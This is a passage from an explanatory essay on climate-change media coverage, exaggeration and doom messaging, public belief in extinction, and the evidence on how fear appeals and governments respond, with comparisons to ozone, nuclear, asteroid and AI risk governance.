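Three well-known cases show how exaggeration happens but not how common it is. To find that out, researchers have to classify a large sample of articles by the same rules. They have mostly done this for a different problem, false balance, in which journalists give two sides equal space even though nearly all the evidence supports one.

The best-known count of how newspapers presented the cause of global warming is in *Balance as bias* (2004), for which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff randomly sampled 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Among the articles that discussed the cause, 53% gave roughly equal attention to human activity and natural variation. Another 35% presented both views but emphasized the human role, 6% emphasized doubts about it,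 and 6% presented only the human role. A careful reader of these newspapers could easily have concluded that scientists were evenly divided.

False balance has since become much less common in newspapers. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), Lucy McAllister and colleagues repeated the analysis with 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 90% of the articles represented the human role in climate change accurately. Some conservative papers, including Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, were accurate less often.

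Both studies measured only whether articles were right about the cause of climate change. An article that blamed human activity and predicted extinction by 2050 would have counted as accurate. So the 90% figure is good evidence that newspapers now reflect the consensus on the cause, but it doesn't show whether they get the severity right.

James Painter, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, addressed that question more directly in *Climate Change in the Media* (2013). He examined about 350 articles from newspapers in six countries and found that 82% contained a "disaster" frame and nearly 80% mentioned uncertainty. Only about a quarter described the danger explicitly in terms of risk. A year later he found that disaster was also a dominant theme in television coverage of the IPCC's fifth assessment.

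Painter's disaster category included any mention of harmful effects, such as rising seas or water shortages, so the 82% does not prove alarmism. The IPCC's own reports are full of such effects. The low figure for explicit risk matters more, because it means that most readers learned that something bad might happen and that scientists were unsure about it, but few learned how likely it was.

The media's choice of studies can also distort the picture, even if every article is accurate. *The climate change research that makes the front page* (Marie-Elodie Perga and colleagues, 2023) compared about 50,000 scientific papers on climate change from 2020 with the 100 that received the most media attention. The media favoured natural science, worldwide effects and projections for the end of the century. They paid much less attention to research on society, technology and possible solutions, so somebody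 who followed only the news would learn very little about, for example, what a town can do about heatwaves.

Climate coverage had also fallen by more than a third from its 2021 record by 2025, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder, which counts articles in newspapers and other outlets around the world. People who rarely see climate news may see mainly the stories dramatic enough to compete with other news, but the Observatory's counts can't show whether this is happening.

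### Playing the danger down

Some coverage still understates the risk. When researchers withdrew the highest emissions scenario in 2026, the Fox News host Greg Gutfeld falsely told viewers that the United Nations had "rescinded all dire predictions" about climate change. The left-leaning watchdog Media Matters collected this and similar remarks in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* quoted a scientist who helped write the scenarios, who said the world is still on course for 2.5–3 °C of warming.

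This reverses the first of the four changes. According to the Associated Press' *FACT FOCUS* (2026), researchers considered the highest scenario unlikely even when they created it. People would see its withdrawal as an admission of error only if they had mistaken it for a forecast. Scientists and journalists made that mistake much easier by calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" for years.

### Doom on social media

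In August 2026 a post on a popular South Korean internet forum told readers to think of humanity as a patient with 20 to 30 years to live. It advised them to stop saving for old age, work through their bucket lists and prepare to accept death. The article *Human extinction within 20 to 30 years* (Chae, 2026; title translated from Korean) traced the post to a real news story and checked its claims.

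The story was about El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that temporarily raises the temperature of the whole planet. The BBC had reported that the one developing in late 2026 might be the strongest on record, and forecasters thought it could make 2027 the hottest year so far. The post went from there to extinction in three steps:

1. The planet has already passed the 1.5 °C limit. In 2024 the average was indeed about 1.55 °C, but the Paris Agreement's goal refers to an average over decades, which is still below 1.5 °C.
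2. Temperatures will keep rising even if emissions stop. The IPCC's best estimate is that once carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, there is almost no further warming from them, though seas go on rising for centuries.
3. Extinction within 20 to 30 years is therefore certain. No IPCC report says so, as Chae points out.

The second step does the most harm, because a person who believes it has no reason to want emissions cut. The mistake is understandable, since climate scientists often say that some changes are irreversible. They are right about ice sheets and sea level, but global temperature behaves differently.

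People who make such claims draw on headlines. In November 2026 Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who has repeatedly predicted that humans will soon die out, posted a video script, *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near* (McPherson, 2026), that quoted Futurism's "uninhabitable" headline from February. In it, he conceded that he had "incorrectly predicted our extinction" and said he had relied on other scholars' work.

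Researchers have measured climate denial on social media more thoroughly than predictions of doom. *Growing polarization around climate change on social media* (2022), by Max Falkenberg and colleagues, studied Twitter during UN climate summits and found a large increase in activity by right-wing accounts opposed to climate action. *The New Climate Denial* (2024), by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, used software to analyse transcripts of about 12,000 YouTube videos from channels known for climate denial. It reported that attacks on climate science, on solutions and on the seriousness of the effects made up 70% of the denial claims in 2023, up from 35% in 2018. The rest were claims that the world isn't warming or that humans aren't responsible. There seems to be no similar count of posts that predict extinction, so it is unclear whether the Korean post is part of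 a growing trend.

### Where the exaggeration starts

Reporters get most of the alarming language in their stories from others, often from press releases. For *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from British universities with the studies they described and with 668 resulting news stories. When a press release exaggerated a finding about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since some findings may be easier for everyone to overstate. The hothouse story also shows that a careful press release doesn't prevent a misleading headline.

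Scientists also use dramatic language. In 2023 William Ripple, later the lead author of the hothouse commentary, said that "life on our planet is clearly under siege", according to Space.com's *Climate change has pushed Earth into 'uncharted territory'*. A journalist who quotes a statement like that, or António Guterres on "mutually assured destruction", is reporting accurately, whatever readers take the words to mean.

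Campaigners have an incentive to choose the most frightening version of a claim, and some of their slogans reach children. Allen described a colleague's 11-year-old who came home in tears after hearing that civilization might not last long enough for her to have children. Scientists hesitate to criticize environmental slogans, he wrote, because people who want to dismiss the whole problem seize on their words. When scientists keep quiet about exaggeration by campaigners they broadly agree with, the correction is left to commentators whom the campaigners don't trust.

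### Does coverage make people expect extinction?

About a quarter of Americans tell pollsters that climate change is likely to cause human extinction. News coverage may contribute to this belief, and some correlations fit this explanation. In the 2021 Rasmussen Reports poll, just over half of MSNBC and CNN fans chose 100 years or less as the time left until extinction. But these correlations may also arise because people choose their news channels. A voter who already fears the worst may prefer a channel that takes climate change seriously, and Democrats are both more worried about the climate and more likely to watch MSNBC.

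Trends over time are no more conclusive. The share of Americans who call extinction likely has fallen slightly since 2022, and climate coverage was declining for much of that period. The two may be connected, but the fall in the polls could be chance, or a war or rising prices could have reduced both climate coverage and worry about the climate. Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 US surveys in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012) and found that concern rose and fell with media coverage, but that coverage itself depended largely on what politicians were saying and on the state of the economy.

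In YouGov's 2019 survey, people in Western countries were less likely to expect extinction than people in most other regions. That is hard to explain if English-language headlines in particular are to blame. Media elsewhere may be just as alarming, or people in hot and poor countries may have more reason to be afraid.

Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, are better than single polls at separating cause from effect. Lauren Feldman and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2008 and again in 2011 for *The Mutual Reinforcement of Media Selectivity and Effects* (2014). People who used more conservative media in 2008 had become less certain by 2011 that global warming was happening, and those who were less certain went on to use more conservative media. Other news sources had the opposite effect. So people's choice of news and their beliefs about climate change seem to influence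 each other, though even a panel study can't rule out a third influence on both, such as friends or a political party.

Experiments can test whether news coverage changes people's beliefs, because the researchers decide at random who reads what. Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed articles to about 2,900 Americans in several rounds for their paper *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes* (2022). Accurate science coverage made people more likely to accept that humans are causing climate change. Much of this effect faded within weeks, and reading a sceptical opinion piece could reverse it. If alarming articles work the same way, one frightening headline probably has little lasting influence, though repeated ones might have more.

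These studies measured concern, views on policy, or belief that warming is real and caused by people. None measured belief in extinction, so we can't assume that the results apply to it. An article might easily persuade someone that climate change is serious without making them think that everyone will die. It might also leave a reader with a vague sense of doom after they have forgotten the facts.

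A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show one random group Futurism's headline, another the Eos article and a third something unrelated. They could then ask everyone to estimate the probability of human extinction from climate change by a set date, and ask again a month later. This would measure the effect of a single story, not of years of similar ones, but it would be the first direct evidence on whether such coverage changes what people expect.

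## How do people and societies respond to the danger?

Frightening messages about climate change make people more willing to share information, but in the largest experiment they didn't increase actions that take more effort. Fear seems to help most when people believe they can reduce the danger, and people who think nothing can be done tend to do less. Governments have set up a scientific panel, signed treaties and subsidized clean energy. These steps have lowered expected warming, but emissions are still far above what governments' own goals require. Belief in human extinction explains little of the response. Governments moved much faster to save the ozone layer, mainly because the chemicals destroying it were cheap to replace.

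### What frightening messages do

The largest experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It randomly assigned each person to one of the 11 or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One approach was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. Another made climate change feel closer in place and time, and a third asked people to write a letter for a child they knew to read in the future.

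Everyone then rated their beliefs and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about eating less meat and dairy on social media. They could also do a deliberately dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

| Outcome | Scale | Most effective approach | Effect of the gloomy message |
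|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and its seriousness | 0–100 | Making it feel closer: +2.3 | At most a small rise |
| Support for climate policies | 0–100 | Letter to a child: +2.6 | At most a small rise on average; a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share information | Yes or no | The gloomy message: +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Tree planting | 0–8 pages | None did better than the control group | A fall |

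These results support both activists who use fear to spread their message and critics who say that gloom discourages people. But the fall in tree planting is hard to interpret. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have had little patience left for a tedious task. Vlasceanu and colleagues still found some negative effects after adjusting for the time spent, and they suggest that the gloomy message may have made planting a tree seem futile. However, two approaches that aren't especially gloomy, the letter to a child and an appeal to work together, also reduced planting, so the experiment is only weak evidence that gloom makes people feel helpless.

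The effects on belief may be small partly because average belief was already about 86 out of 100. Experts are also poor at guessing what works. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict the results for the American participants. For tree planting, neither group's predictions were more accurate than assuming no effect.

Two American experiments from 2026 found similarly modest effects on attitudes and somewhat larger ones on activism. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested on 13,544 people the ten messaging strategies that researchers cite most often. Six of the messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes.

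Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 approaches on 31,324 people. The most consistently effective approach described successful campaigns and told people that joining in could make them happier and connect them with others. It raised public advocacy, such as signing up for a newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy, such as writing to a representative, by 6. A message about keeping America's nature pure and sacred raised donations by about 7% of the maximum amount. This is more encouraging than Voelkel and colleagues' result, though the two teams tested different messages.

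Nobody knows how long such effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, which was too few to tell.

### Fear with and without a way out

Frightening messages reliably change people's attitudes, according to a 2015 analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues that combined many experiments (cited in Rode and Ditto, 2021). The effect was stronger when the message also described what people could do.

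According to a theory called the extended parallel process model, people's response to a threat depends on how serious they think it is for them and whether they think they can do anything effective about it. People who consider the threat serious try to control the danger if they think they can act effectively. If they feel powerless, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or denying the problem. People ignore threats that seem minor.

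Climate change is a difficult case for this model because an individual can't stop global warming the way a frightened smoker can quit. People also have to believe that others will act. This fits follow-up analyses by Goldwert and colleagues, which suggest that the message about successful campaigns worked mainly by strengthening people's belief that acting together makes a difference.

O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *Fear Won't Do It*, studied how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones were good at attracting attention but generally poor at getting people personally involved. Less threatening images that connected with everyday concerns worked better. *Can you picture it* (2025) says that media depictions of the climate future are often apocalyptic, and that researchers still disagree about whether constant fear motivates people or overwhelms them.

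Part of the disagreement may come from treating all pessimism as the same. Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, distinguish two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt:

- **Constructive hope:** people can solve the problem, and more of them are starting to act.
- **False hope:** God or nature will solve it without us.
- **Constructive doubt:** people could solve it but may not do enough.
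- **Fatalistic doubt:** nothing that people do can make a difference.

In a survey of 1,310 Americans, constructive hope and constructive doubt were associated with more support for climate policy and more political engagement, while false hope and fatalistic doubt were associated with less of each. So a person can be quite pessimistic about what humanity will do and still be politically active.

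The data are from 2013 and show correlations, so people who already disliked climate policy may have adopted fatalism as a reason to oppose it. The fatalists in this study also thought that climate change was in the hands of God or Mother Nature. Someone who believes that past emissions have already doomed humanity reaches the same practical conclusion for a different reason, and may differ from them in other ways.

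A simple calculation shows why the perceived chance of extinction is a poor guide to whether somebody will act. What should matter is how much action changes that chance:

reason to act = risk if people do nothing − risk if people act

Cutting emissions can't reduce the risk of extinction for someone who thinks it is 90% whatever people do, but someone who thinks it would lower the risk from 10% to 5% sees an enormous benefit, because everyone's life is at stake. Telling the second person that the risk is really 90% would motivate them more only if they still thought people could reduce it. Most Americans who call extinction likely don't say it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change, so most of them don't seem to be fatalists.

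Two small British studies look more directly at fear and doom. In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people how strongly they were feeling each of ten emotions. Support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more dread. Neither emotion predicted how many trees people planted in the same dull task.

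The title overstates the findings. Participants were asked about their feelings in general, not their feelings about the climate, and the emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Gradidge and colleagues also tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and we would expect one or two of those 30 tests to pass the usual statistical threshold by chance.

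In the other study, *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026), 521 people saw a simulated social media feed containing both doom headlines and ordinary climate headlines. On a scale from 1 to 7, the control group rated the doom headlines 4.4 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.3. Each extra point of manipulativeness in people's ratings of the doom headlines went with a 0.13-point drop, on a five-point scale, in how often they intended to do things such as save energy.

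O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that doom messages may undermine action. But everyone in their experiment saw the doom headlines, so the results can't show what people would have intended to do without them. Right-leaning participants found climate headlines more manipulative than left-leaning participants did, and they may have intended to do less whatever they read. The main analysis did not adjust for political leaning.

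The experiment gives better evidence about a possible remedy, a short video on emotional manipulation. About half the participants watched it before seeing the feed. It showed examples such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". These participants then rated the doom headlines 5.3 and shared fewer of them, while their rating of ordinary climate headlines stayed the same. So people can learn to be suspicious of doom headlines without becoming more suspicious of climate news in general.

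Extinction Rebellion deliberately used fear in its campaign. *Hope, Fear and the Extinction Rebellion* (Ettinger, 2019) described the group's website as covered in skulls and hourglasses, and its campaign as focused much more on the effects of climate change than on solutions. The group got thousands of people onto the streets, which is some evidence that fear can mobilize those who are already concerned. But its supporters were also joining a movement with a plan, and the company of other protesters may have motivated them as much as fear did.

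Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about the environment, thinks this approach does harm. In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, she describes a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion asking schoolchildren what they would do "if" they grew up. She calls such messages cruel, false and ineffective, and would rather tell children what people can still do. Published estimates of extinction risk support her claim that the messages are false. The evidence on whether they are ineffective is more mixed. Fear appeals work in some circumstances, but there is little reason to think they work when they convince a child of certain death.

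### Anxiety and plans for children

Many people worry about climate change, but fewer find that the worry disrupts their lives. In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) asked 2,087 British adults in 2022 and 2023 how often thoughts about climate change made it hard to sleep, concentrate, work or have fun with family and friends. They classed 37% as having no climate anxiety, 49% as having mild anxiety and 14% as having high anxiety. The threshold for "high" was just above an average answer of "rarely", so the 14% includes people with fairly infrequent symptoms.

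In the ten-country survey by Hickman and colleagues, more than 45% of young people said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Younger people are more anxious about the climate than older people, and the survey included several poor countries where climate change is already doing serious harm. A question about any negative effect is also easier to say yes to than one about how often a person loses sleep.

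Evidence is mixed on whether climate anxiety leads to action. Wolstenholme and colleagues found that anxious people were more likely to intend some kind of activism, such as supporting disruptive protests or persuading relatives to cut their emissions, but they also cite several studies with conflicting results. Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed 32 countries and found that climate anxiety was linked to environmentally friendly behaviour in 25 of them, but to activism in only 12. Clayton and Karazsia found no link with behaviour in the United States. In an Australian survey, people who felt anxious or afraid about climate change took part in less collective action.

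Different definitions of anxiety explain some of this. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* divides a common anxiety scale into its parts. The part about engagement predicted what American students did for the environment, while the parts about distress had weaker and less consistent links. The engagement result is close to circular, since people who score high on engagement are already acting or want to. The weaker links for distress suggest that it adds little to a person's efforts. Taking action could also cause anxiety, because activists spend a lot of time reading and talking about climate change.

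Some people say they want fewer children because of climate change. The systematic review *From conception to care* reports that in several studies, especially European ones, people who were very concerned about climate change had weaker intentions to have children. *The association between women's climate change anxiety, awareness of maternal–fetal health impacts* found only a weak relationship between women's climate anxiety and their desire to avoid pregnancy. These studies measure intentions, which often differ from what people later do. Money, housing and relationships also affect the decision.

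A parent who fears extinction in particular is probably overestimating the danger to the child. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 over the next century is lower than an American child's chance of dying before age five, roughly 6 in 1,000. But a prospective parent may be worried about heatwaves, wars or the child's own emissions, which Ord's estimate does not cover.

### What governments have done

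Governments created the IPCC in 1988 and adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and must report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. Nearly every country, including China and India, joined because the terms were weaker. Those terms also let governments set weak targets, or set ambitious ones and do little to meet them.

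Ruhl and Craig, two American legal scholars, argued that a government science agency should assess extreme climate risks. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to produce conclusions everyone can accept. But they thought few other bodies could match its legitimacy, and that other countries would distrust an agency that belonged to one government. They want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change and would welcome other assessments alongside it.

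The biggest success has been in technology. According to the IPCC's sixth assessment, the cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, that of lithium-ion batteries also by 85%, and that of wind power by 55%. Solar panels follow a fairly regular pattern in which the price drops by about 20% each time the total number ever made doubles. After n doublings,

price = starting price × 0.8ⁿ.

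Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in total production, would therefore cut the price by 89%. Germany and a few other countries paid high prices for solar power early on, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded production enormously. Their spending made panels cheaper for everyone, including countries with no climate policy. This matters because a country pays the whole cost of cutting its own emissions and gets only a small share of the benefit, but it saves money by buying cheap solar power.

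Technology and policy have together lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7 °C. But in 2022, Kemp and colleagues noted that emissions were still rising after 30 years of work under the UN climate convention. The latest pledges are far too weak to meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

### Did fear of extinction drive the response?

Politicians have used extreme language about climate change from the beginning. Kemp and colleagues point out that a major conference in Toronto in 1988 declared that the consequences could be "second only to a global nuclear war". So fear of catastrophe probably helped to put climate change on the agenda, but it is hard to find a major policy that depended on believing that humanity will die out.

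The strongest evidence of Extinction Rebellion's influence comes from Britain. Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, shortly after the group's blockades in London, and in June it passed a law requiring net-zero emissions by 2050. The protests may have made the law easier to pass, but they did not start the process, because the government had already asked its official climate advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, shortly before the group's launch.

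Support for climate policy is also much broader than belief in extinction. In the 63-country experiment, average support was about 72 out of 100, and a majority in every country favoured action. In the United States, only about a quarter of adults think extinction is likely. Many governments had other reasons to subsidize clean energy, such as creating jobs, reducing air pollution or importing less fuel.

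Comparing countries doesn't reveal much effect of a sense of doom on climate policy either. In the survey by Hickman and colleagues, young Indians were far more likely than young Finns to say that humanity is doomed, yet Finland aims to be carbon neutral by 2035 and India to reach net zero by 2070. Wealth explains much of the difference between these targets, and two countries are weak evidence, but we would not expect this pattern if a sense of doom strongly influenced policy.

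Fear of extinction could still matter if it motivates a small number of very committed people. A movement needs organizers willing to give up their weekends or risk arrest, and an average across the public won't show why they do it. Researchers would have to follow activists over time to find out.

### How the world has handled other dangers

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* covers climate change alongside weapons of mass destruction, military uses of AI and asteroids. Some of these dangers are easier for people to deal with than others.

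| Danger | How visible is it? | Who pays to reduce it? | How soon do people see results? | Is there a cheap substitute? | Main institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Heat and floods are visible, but their cause is not | Nearly everyone who uses energy | Decades | Increasingly for electricity and cars, less so for steel, cement and flying | IPCC, Paris Agreement |
| Ozone loss | Satellite images of a "hole" | A small chemical industry and its customers | Decades | Yes, within a few years | Montreal Protocol with its own scientific panels |
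| Nuclear winter | Never seen; known from models | Nuclear-armed states, which give up some military power | Warheads are countable, but the risk is not | No | Arms control treaties, many of them now lapsed |
| Asteroid impact | Telescopes can find the objects | A few space agencies | Years | Not needed | NASA's surveys, a UN-backed warning network |
| Advanced AI | Experts disagree about the signs of danger | AI companies and their users | Unclear | Unclear | New scientific panels, few binding rules |

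The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established the cause. Every UN member eventually joined. The world has since phased out about 99% of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the planet by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

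People were afraid of skin cancer, an ordinary danger, and a solution was available. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, and the largest could profit from selling replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay to switch. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace because they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and whole countries depend on the income from them.

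Nuclear winter is the clearest case of a worst-case scenario affecting politics. Scientists publicized the idea in 1983, and Kemp and colleagues cite its influence on disarmament as evidence that knowing the worst cases can compel action. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, but the Cold War ended in the same period, so it is difficult to say how much the science contributed. The remaining weapons could still cause a nuclear winter. Partial success is worth more with climate change, because halving emissions roughly halves further warming.

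Asteroid detection is the best example of people acting on a danger that could kill everyone. In 1998 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and NASA reached that goal in about 2010. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Such programmes cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which one rich country can afford alone, and hardly anyone loses money from them. A remote chance of extinction was enough to justify this modest expense, but it may not be enough to justify replacing the world's energy system.

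Researchers and governments have borrowed from the climate response to deal with advanced AI. About 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. But the IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each assessment, which would be far too slow for a technology that changes within months. AI companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

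### Which lessons carry over

A trusted scientific body is useful for any of these dangers, but the IPCC's history shows that good assessments don't make governments act. The Montreal Protocol links assessments to action more closely. Its scientific panels report at least every four years, and its members can then tighten the existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. Other agreements could copy this process if governments are willing to accept limits at all.

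Making the safer choice cheaper also seems to work better than frightening people, as both CFC replacements and solar panels suggest. This is harder to do with nuclear weapons, because a government that thinks its arsenal keeps it safe from invasion has no cheaper way to get the same security. Research that makes safe AI systems cheaper or more useful than dangerous ones might help in a similar way, but nobody has shown that it will.

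Warming builds up gradually, so governments can make mistakes and correct some of them, whereas a nuclear war could start within an hour. The climate also has no intentions, so deterrence and bluffing, which are central to nuclear strategy, do not work on it. Jens Orback of the Global Challenges Foundation writes that the Greenland ice sheet "does not respond to threats but to temperature". Countries can still use deterrence and bluffing against each other in climate negotiations.

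Kemp and colleagues propose a "tail risk treaty" for the climate, in which countries would agree in advance to take stronger measures if warning signs of abrupt change appear. Asteroid monitoring already has a modest version of this. Its warning network issues an alert when an object at least 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. It issued one in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose estimated chance of impact rose to about 3% before better observations brought it close to zero. Astronomers can calculate such probabilities from an asteroid's orbit, but climate scientists can't yet do the same for the collapse of an ocean current or an ice sheet, so countries in the treaty would first have to agree on what counts as a warning.
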